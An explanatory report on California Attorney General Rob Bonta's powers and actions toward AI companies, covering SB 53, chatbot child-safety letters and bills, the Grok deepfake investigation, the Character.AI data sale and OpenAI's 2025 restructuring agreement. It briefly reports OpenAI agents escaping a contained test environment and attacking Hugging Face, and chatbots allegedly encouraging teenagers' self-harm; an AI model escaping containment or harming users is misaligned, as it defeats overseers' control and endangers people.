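# Rob Bonta's public positions and record as a regulator of AI companies

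## What powers does Bonta have over AI companies, and when did AI become a priority?

Rob Bonta is the attorney general of California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading AI companies are based. The attorney general is the state's top lawyer and heads the California Department of Justice (hereafter "the attorney general's office"), which enforces state law in civil court and supervises charities. Bonta, a Democrat born in the Philippines, studied law at Yale, then joined the Alameda city council in 2010 and the State Assembly, the lower house of the legislature, in 2012. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him attorney general in April 2021 to replace Xavier Becerra, who had become US secretary of health and human services. Bonta won a full term in November 2022 with 59% of the vote, and another in November 2026.

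No California agency licenses AI models before their release. Most of Bonta's power over AI companies comes from laws that legislators wrote with other businesses in mind, and his office has had to work out how far those laws apply to AI companies.

### The general tools

The broadest of them is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the ban covers anything "unlawful", the office can treat a breach of almost any other statute as a breach of this one too. A court can order the company to stop, return money it took from customers, and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Judges decide case by case what counts as one violation, so the total could be large even for a company with billions in revenue. A million violations at the full rate would come to $2.5 billion.

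Public nuisance, an older doctrine, covers conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Bonta's office does not have to find a customer whom the company deceived. A court can order the company to end the conduct and to fix the conditions it created or pay to have them fixed. Bonta used this doctrine in the November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which also accused the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

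The office's authority to supervise charitable assets applies to far fewer companies but gives it more power over them. A nonprofit must use its property for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can go to court if it does not. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it could not easily change its structure over Bonta's objection. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation, followed by negotiations and concessions on safety and the use of the charity's assets. Anthropic has never been a charity, so the office does not have this authority over it.

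The office routinely uses privacy law to examine companies' data practices. The California Consumer Privacy Act entitles people to know how businesses collect, use and share their personal information, and it limits that use to purposes a consumer would reasonably expect. The office often enforces it by "sweep", sending letters to many firms in one industry and then pursuing those that appear non-compliant. In January 2026 it wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels about surveillance pricing, which sets individual prices from personal data, and asked for details of their pricing experiments. The settlements have been modest. *Cybercrime & Technology* (2026), a collection of releases from the California Attorney General's Office, includes 2025 settlements of $1.4 million with the game company Jam City and $1.55 million with the health publisher Healthline. None of the companies whose privacy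 settlements appear in the releases, which also include Sephora, DoorDash and Sling TV, develops advanced AI models.

Bonta's office can issue an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, before it sues anyone. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. This power matters more for AI than for most industries because developers hold almost all the evidence about how they tested their models. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

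A letter from Bonta cannot by itself force a company to act. A cease and desist letter demands that a company stop a practice and warns of a lawsuit if it continues. After receiving one, the company can no longer claim ignorance. Joint letters with other states add pressure by showing companies how many states might sue. In August 2025, Bonta and 47 other attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies about sexual deepfakes, though they could only request information and commitments.

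Bonta can also push for new laws. An attorney general has no vote in the legislature but may sponsor a bill, which in California means proposing it to a legislator who then carries it. He can also take the smaller step of publicly endorsing a bill, as he did in September 2025 with AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to restrict companion chatbots for children.

### SB 53

One California statute, SB 53, deals directly with the most capable AI models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version,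 the threshold for catastrophe was more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the bill prescribed no particular standard for the plans, leaving developers to choose how to manage the risks.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer is liable if it fails to publish what the law requires, fails to report an incident, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. The last of these is probably the most useful to Bonta, because it lets a court enforce a company's voluntary promises. The penalties are small for the companies with the heaviest duties. Those developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for a single violation is at most 0.2% of what they earn in a year.

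An earlier version of the bill would have given the attorney general more power, letting him run the incident-reporting system and update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation as the technology changed. Reports now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California State Assembly committee staff recorded that, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to issue regulations. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Bonta therefore cannot adjust the scope of the law he enforces, and he has no auditors' reports to help him find violations.

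### From occasional letters to a top priority

Bonta made his first general statement on AI policy in June 2023, as one of 23 attorneys general who sent a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. They proposed independent standards for AI "transparency, testing, assessments, and audits", as IAPP's *State attorneys general call for federal AI regulation* (2023) reported. They also wanted any federal regime to leave states "concurrent enforcement authority", so that states could enforce the same rules alongside the federal government. Tennessee, Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut led the effort, and California was among the states that joined (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2023).

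Bonta's next statements on AI covered narrower subjects. Also in 2023, he joined attorneys general from 54 states and territories in asking Congress to set up an expert commission on AI and child sexual abuse material. In 2024 he sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a comment on AI and illegal robocalls. Before that year's election, he warned voters about false claims over where, when and how to vote. His office's alert, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Consumer Alert on the Spread of Election Misinformation*, lists AI and social media among the places where people look for election news, but the dramatic increase in falsehoods it describes is on social media.

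The largest AI fight in California in 2024 was over SB 1047, a safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have given Bonta new powers over AI developers. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to submit their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The version that the California State Senate's judiciary committee analyzed would also have created a Frontier Model Division to advise the attorney general on possible violations.

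One point in dispute was how early the attorney general could sue. The original text would have let the office sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. After an amendment that Anthropic requested, it could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* treats this as the most significant change to the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, arguing that it could give the public a "false sense of security".

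Bonta does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. He was not among its co-sponsors, although he stood to gain as much authority from it as any official in the state. Attorneys general sometimes keep quiet about bills they would have to enforce, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought. It does suggest that catastrophic risk from AI was not yet an issue he wanted to lead on.

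Bonta first made a substantial statement of his own about AI on January 13, 2025, when he issued two legal advisories, one for businesses in general and one for health care. In them, he argued that existing California law, including anti-discrimination statutes, already applies to AI. He also pointed businesses to new AI laws that had taken effect on January 1. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025), Bonta acknowledged that AI might be changing quickly but said California was "not the wild west".

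Lawyers who advise companies disagreed slightly about how bold the advisories were. WilmerHale's *California AG Issues AI Advisories* (2025) described the message as familiar because the Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies had taken the same line under President Biden. McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) read the documents as a sign that Bonta was willing to "push the limits" of existing law. Both readings can be right. Bonta borrowed the legal theory, but he adopted it a week before the administration that had promoted it left office. A state acting on the theory would soon have few federal agencies taking the same approach.

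The two advisories created no new duties and matter mainly because they showed where the office thought its authority lay. They also mark an increase in the pace of its AI work. A September 2025 press release summarizing the California Attorney General's Office's work on emerging technology listed only two AI items from before 2025, the robocall comment and the letter on child abuse material. The rest of the AI work it listed dated from the previous nine months, and much of that work concerned children and chatbots.

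Bonta spent a good part of 2025 defending the states' right to regulate AI. If federal law preempted, or overrode, state law, he could lose SB 53 and perhaps parts of the older tools. He wrote to congressional leaders several times against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which failed in July. In November he joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general against a similar provision in the annual defense bill. In December he and 23 others objected to the FCC's suggestion that it might use its own regulatory authority to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The 2023 request for concurrent enforcement rested on the same principle, but by 2025 the states were trying to keep powers they already had.

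By the autumn of 2026, Bonta was speaking about AI with more urgency. On September 30, at a business conference run by the entertainment news site TheWrap, he said his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. "It's a top priority for our office," he said, and "all hands on deck". Cheng (2026), in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, linked the remarks to safety warnings from the companies themselves. Bonta also confirmed that the office was examining an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around that time, the office announced a formal investigation and a subpoena concerning OpenAI; for the rest of the industry, it spoke of monitoring compliance with state law.

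### The 2026 election

The interview took place five weeks before election day, but AI seems to have played little part in the campaign. Bonta was running for re-election as attorney general, not for the open governorship, and he promised above all to counter the Trump administration's effect on California. His campaign website cited more than 50 lawsuits against the administration. His Republican opponent, Michael Gates, an Orange County city administrator who had served briefly in Trump's Justice Department, promised more money for local law enforcement and better management of funds. The Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026) mentions no pledge about AI from either candidate.

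Bonta led Gates 63.6% to 36.4% in the early count on November 3, a wider margin than his 56.6% to 37.9% lead in the June primary. Law360 called the win "decisive" in *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates*. The final figures may differ slightly, since the secretary of state has until December 11 to certify them, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026). Because the margin was so large and AI got so little attention, the result is hard to read as approval or disapproval of how Bonta has handled the industry.

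Less than two weeks later, Bonta sued OpenAI. His office titled the announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), reworking a line he had used in January 2025. California limits its attorneys general to two terms, so Bonta will pursue the suit without running for this office again. From January 2027, the governor who signs or vetoes any AI bill he backs will be Xavier Becerra, his predecessor as attorney general. Kuang (2026) reported Becerra's easy victory on the same night in *California picks Xavier Becerra to replace Gavin Newsom as governor*.

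## What has Bonta done about harm to children and sexual deepfakes?

In August 2025, Bonta and 43 other attorneys general wrote in an open letter to AI companies that social media had hurt children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough" (quoted in 404 Media, 2025). They expected AI's potential harms to "dwarf" those of social media and said governments should not repeat the delay with AI.

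The case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows how long the delay can be. Newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health. California helped lead an investigation and was among 29 states that sued in 2023. They accused Meta of designing features to hook children, hiding the risks and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

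The settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and blocks their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop showing these users "like" counts, drop filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and accept an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the judge approved the deal within hours. Meta denied liability, according to the Daily Journal.

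Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, but the average annual payment is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. Meta also said that 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and together paying a matching sum. That condition probably explains why Bonta's office gave California's share as a range, from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The changes to the apps matter more than the money because a court can enforce them. Child-safety experts had long dismissed Meta's voluntary features as window dressing. No other action by Bonta on children's safety has produced such specific changes to a product, though this one took five years from the first news reports and the product was not a chatbot.

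### Two letters about chatbots

The open letter of August 25, 2025 went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI. The attorneys general of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina led it, and Bonta was one of 40 others who signed, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's list.

The attorneys general wrote mainly about Meta, whose internal guidelines, obtained by Reuters, had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children and engage in romantic roleplay. They also cited a lawsuit in which a family alleged that a Character.AI chatbot persuaded their child to commit suicide, and another over a chatbot that allegedly told a teenager it was okay to kill parents who had limited screen time. They said the companies had a "legal obligation" to children as consumers, according to Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies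 they 'will be held accountable'*. Bonta's January 2025 advisories rested on the same theory. The signatories proposed no specific enforcement action, and it is hard to trace any product change to the letter alone.

Eleven days later, Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings wrote to the board of OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. They were reviewing the company's plan to restructure and had met its lawyers in Wilmington that week. They cited "deeply troubling reports" about chatbots and the suicide of a young Californian, WBOC reported. "The recent deaths are unacceptable," they wrote. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

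This letter carried more weight than the first because OpenAI needed its senders' cooperation to restructure. *Too Much Chatter?*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, noted their reminder that the restructuring was "subject to review". Bonta had no such leverage over Meta or Character.AI.

By September 23, Bonta's tone had softened. He said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and by what the company had done since a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. He found OpenAI responsive to his concerns about children, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had by then announced parental controls that would alert parents when a child seemed to be in distress, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline. The announcement came after the lawsuit but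 before the September letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it, though the months of review before the letter may have helped.

California does not appear to have joined any other state's lawsuit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Bonta brought California's own case in November 2026.

### Chatbot bills

Bonta endorsed Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 soon after the September letter but did not sponsor it. The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable of" certain harms. These included encouraging self-harm, providing therapy, having sexually explicit conversations and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety. Bonta could have sought up to $25,000 per violation, ten times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, and parents could have sued for damages.

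The dispute was about the words "foreseeably capable". A chatbot can produce almost any text, so a developer would have struggled to show that its chatbot could not foreseeably say any of these things to a child. Supporters could answer that a product with that defect should not be sold to children. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether.

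OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, less than a month after Bonta praised its responsiveness. Within a day of the veto, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Bauer-Kahan responded, "AI Companies Will Always Choose Profits Over Children's Lives" (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*, 2025). Altman's plan concerned adults, so it did not contradict what OpenAI had told Bonta about children. The lobbying is better evidence that the company's cooperation had limits, because OpenAI was willing to add safety features but opposed a law that would have let Bonta penalize it if they failed.

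The same day, Newsom signed a narrower chatbot law, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. AB 1064 would have gone further by keeping many of these chatbots away from children.

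That day, however, Newsom signed a bill that Bonta himself had sponsored. It puts warning labels on social media, the California Attorney General's office announced.

On November 4, 2026, Bonta reaffirmed his support for the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, S. 1748, as part of a bipartisan coalition of 45 attorneys general. The bill covers emerging technologies, including some of the riskiest features of social media. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026) stresses that the Senate version lets states continue their own work to protect children. This is consistent with Bonta's opposition to federal preemption.

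### Sexual images made with Grok

Bonta's August 2025 letters about sexual deepfakes went to search and payment companies, which only indirectly helped people make or spread the deepfakes. Five months later he had a more direct target in Elon Musk's company xAI, which had opened image generation and editing to all users of its chatbot Grok in December. People used Grok to "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs, and many of the results appeared on X, Musk's social media platform.

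On January 14, 2026, Bonta announced an investigation focused on Grok's "spicy mode", a feature for generating explicit content that xAI had used as a selling point, according to CyberScoop's *California AG launches investigation into X's sexualized deepfakes*. His office cited an analysis of 20,000 images that xAI's system generated between Christmas and New Year, which found that more than half depicted people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children. The child-safety group Common Sense Media praised Bonta for "swift, decisive action" in its *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026).

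Two days later he sent xAI a cease and desist letter. He cited four sets of laws:

- Civil Code section 1708.86, on sexually explicit digital images of people who did not consent, which Bauer-Kahan's AB 621 had strengthened from January 1.
- Penal Code sections 311 and following, on child sexual abuse material.
- Penal Code section 647(j)(4), on distributing intimate images without consent.
- The Unfair Competition Law.

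Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating or publishing such images and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. The second demand addresses an obvious defense, that users made the images and the company only supplied a tool. For sexual images of minors, he included anyone who "appears to be" under 18, which would cover wholly invented children. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

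By then xAI had already restricted Grok's image editing to paying subscribers. Late on January 14 it announced limits for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026), and said it would block such images where they are illegal. Bonta told the company he appreciated these steps but that their effect was unclear, CalMatters reported. He can claim little credit for them, because they preceded his letter and xAI was also under pressure from other governments, including Malaysia and Indonesia, which announced temporary bans.

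The matter was still open a month later, on February 17, when Bonta said his office was in discussions with xAI and wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He complained that the company had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers generate some sexualized content. He added that even stopping completely "doesn't mean you get a pass on what you did". He was also building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" to give his office more in-house expertise, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

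Bonta does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or a settlement since. Virginia and Oregon went further on November 23, when they sued Musk's companies, including the former xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, under their consumer protection laws. Virginia argued that the move to paying subscribers had simply made the images "profitable" and that people could still make them through a separate Grok app and website. The state is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the company said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

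It is unclear why Bonta has not yet sued, since California has a comparable consumer law and a statute written for deepfakes. Talks may be continuing in private. Sam Dordulian, a former sex crimes prosecutor who now represents victims, told CalMatters that X and xAI appeared to be violating AB 621. But he also said victims often struggle to use the existing laws because those laws require someone to distribute the images. One client, a nanny, found that an employer had made sexual images of her from her Instagram photos and kept them on an iPad. She had to sue for negligence and emotional distress. The distribution requirement is less of an obstacle for images posted publicly on X than for those that users make in the Grok app and keep.

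Jennifer Gibson of Psst, a group that gives free legal help to technology whistleblowers, pointed to another weakness, which is that California's new protections for AI whistleblowers, part of SB 53, cover only catastrophic risks. Former X employees had described seeing Grok generate illegal sexual material, but the law does little to encourage insiders to provide this kind of evidence, which an investigation like Bonta's needs.

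### Character.AI's chat histories

Bonta's latest action on children's safety took place in a bankruptcy court. In 2026, Character.AI, whose chatbots play friends, therapists and romantic partners, settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. It filed for bankruptcy that October, then put its platform up for auction, along with the private conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

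Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia first set nine conditions on Character.AI's asset sale, but the company's draft contract left out all of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On November 24, Bonta announced that he had joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposing the sale, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The coalition argued that state law barred Character.AI from selling users' personal information, especially chats that people had written as minors, and that no buyer could take over the platform without the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require.

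The coalition asked the judge to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. It also objected to the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the proposed contract put no limits on how this buyer could use or resell the data. The judge let the bidder stay but made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

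Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from its opening offer of $10 million. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the terms now exclude all accounts of under-18 users and their data. The company did not credit the attorneys general, but the exclusion matches a central part of what they had asked for a week earlier, and their objection very likely contributed to it. This is the clearest result so far of Bonta's actions on chatbots, though he shares it with 41 colleagues.

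The result is also partial, because the announced exclusion covers only users who are under 18. About 19 million adult accounts will go to the buyer with their chat histories, and some of those adults may have been minors when they wrote their chats. Character.AI says the transfer is necessary for people to keep using the service, and it rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer.

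The buyer will also get the company's AI models. Before the auction, Bryan Jones argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) that the company might have built its core assets from data it had no right to collect. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had made the models. Excluding children's accounts from the sale does not resolve this concern, because a model can retain what it learned from conversations that the buyer never receives. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

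## What did Bonta obtain from OpenAI in 2025, and was it enough?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, which they incorporated in Delaware and ran from California. They declared in its certificate of incorporation that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and ruled out using its income or assets to benefit private individuals. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

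In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. It capped investors' returns and the nonprofit's board kept control, so OpenAI could argue that the charity's property still served the mission. Giving up that control might mean giving away something the charity held for the public. Bonta had a say because California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI had registered with his office as a charity in 2017, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

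### The plan that OpenAI dropped

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, first wrote to Bonta about OpenAI on January 9, 2024. The nonprofit's board had fired Altman less than two months earlier, and he had returned within days. The group wrote again on March 5. In a third letter, it argued that the for-profit affiliate now effectively controlled the nonprofit. If so, California law required the state to dissolve the nonprofit and give the value of its assets to other charities, the group wrote in *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*.

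Bonta's year-and-a-half investigation seems to have begun in the spring of 2024. That December, OpenAI proposed having its whole business run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care, education and science. The Markup (2025) reported that Bonta's office asked OpenAI for information about the plan and the value of its assets by January 8, 2025, but that the office would not say whether OpenAI had answered.

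On April 9, more than 50 organizations, including nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, petitioned Bonta to sue. They wanted him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and move those assets to an independent nonprofit. They valued the assets at up to $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. They modeled their request on the 1990s, when regulators required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund independent foundations. Blue Cross of California gave two such foundations more than $3 billion in stock.

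Musk had also asked the state to join his lawsuit against OpenAI, which challenged the same plan. Bonta's office refused on April 14. The office wrote that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI. His lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure. The office continued to investigate OpenAI's plan.

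On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, its lawyers argued in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that there would be no "conversion" for Bonta to stop, because only the for-profit subsidiary would change its legal form. They rejected the comparison with cases from the 1990s because those relied on statutes written for health facilities. They also said an independent valuation had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value for the assets it transferred in 2019.

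The lawyers' last two points are arguable, but the first made much of the petition out of date. Bonta and Jennings, his Delaware counterpart, can claim much of the credit. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had made the decision after "engagement with your office" and Jennings's, and Jennings later said that she and Bonta had prompted the change. OpenAI had a financial reason to resist them, since it had to complete its restructuring by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round.

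Keeping the nonprofit in charge did not settle what "control" would mean. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, AI policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but lacked detail. Not For Private Gain (2025) therefore judged the plan by what Delaware law would require if OpenAI promised nothing more. Bonta and Jennings spent the next five months negotiating further promises.

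### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office and OpenAI reached an agreement on October 27, 2025, the day before OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the agreement in 28 numbered paragraphs. Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization in return for OpenAI's commitments.

If OpenAI broke a commitment, Bonta could take it to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose jurisdiction both sides accepted. The agreement sets no fines, so he would most likely ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He could also argue that his promise no longer held, because he made it on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. He kept all his other legal rights, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But a judge would probably be more reluctant to undo a completed recapitalization than to stop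 a planned one.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company through "Class N" shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights last only while the Foundation holds the Class N shares, which its board can give up. Bonta could sue if the company acted without the required approval. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), he could also use his authority as a charity regulator to take action against the Foundation's directors if they kept company directors who were undermining the mission.

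The agreement also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. In its May letter, OpenAI had described the usual balancing of interests in a public benefit corporation. The requirement is probably the most valuable commitment that the attorneys general added after May.

The rule is also hard to enforce, because a director who rejects a safety measure to save money can usually give another reason. Bonta would need minutes, messages or testimony to prove the real motive, and the agreement does not require OpenAI to record why it made each safety decision. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to demand such records. The group also regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. The rule probably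 would not have covered OpenAI's campaign against AB 1064, the children's chatbot bill that Bonta had endorsed.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, and send Bonta a copy. The Foundation must also warn him before any material change to the committee's authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. If the committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, Bonta could pursue its members for failing in their duty to the charity.

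The committee's power is less clear before a release. It oversees both the development and the deployment of models, and it can require "mitigation measures", but releases are the only thing the agreement expressly allows it to halt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from internal tests. A September 2024 board document sets out the committee's authority in more detail, but OpenAI has not published it.

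The Foundation must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count, and he can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, so if he objected, he would have about three weeks to negotiate or ask a judge to intervene. Senior company staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter, which should give him some earlier warning.

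Bonta's office, in its statement on the deal, gave OpenAI's commitment to remain in California the same prominence as safety and charitable assets, but the commitment is one of the agreement's weakest terms. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state only "subject to" its directors' duties under Delaware law and the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission. Directors who thought the mission required a move could argue that the agreement allowed it. Bonta could contest that in court, but he can count only on being notified.

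Delaware obtained nearly the same terms as California, except for the two about headquarters. California's document is a contract that OpenAI signed, while Delaware's is a statement by Jennings that she does not object. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain, describes the California memorandum as binding. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

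The two states also described their financial reviews differently. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's agreement mentions Bonta's advisers but does not name them. It says he relied on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

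### How the objections hold up

Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. It had reportedly held only about 2% before, but it lost its right to all profits above the investors' caps. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen had already asked them to turn down a smaller stake. It is hard to tell whether the exchange was fair because OpenAI has not disclosed the old caps or the full terms on which the Foundation will get more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

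The agreement does not set the size of the Foundation's stake or how quickly it must spend its money. In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of a stake that had grown to nearly $200 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that a private foundation would have to spend 5%. The financial part of Bonta's claim therefore depends more on the Foundation's choices than on anything he can enforce.

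Critics told CalMatters they were more worried that the Foundation might control the company in name only, because the same people could sit on both boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," said Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee but said much would depend on its members, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

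The text supports much of this criticism. It gave OpenAI a year to find just one more director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to the coalition's *OpenAI Report Card*. They must attend annual training on their separate duties, but training does little to resolve a conflict of interest. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who counts as independent.

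Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow ownership, nearly all the other shareholders would have to agree while the Foundation holds 26%. A smaller proportion of them would be enough if OpenAI diluted the Foundation's stake by selling new shares.

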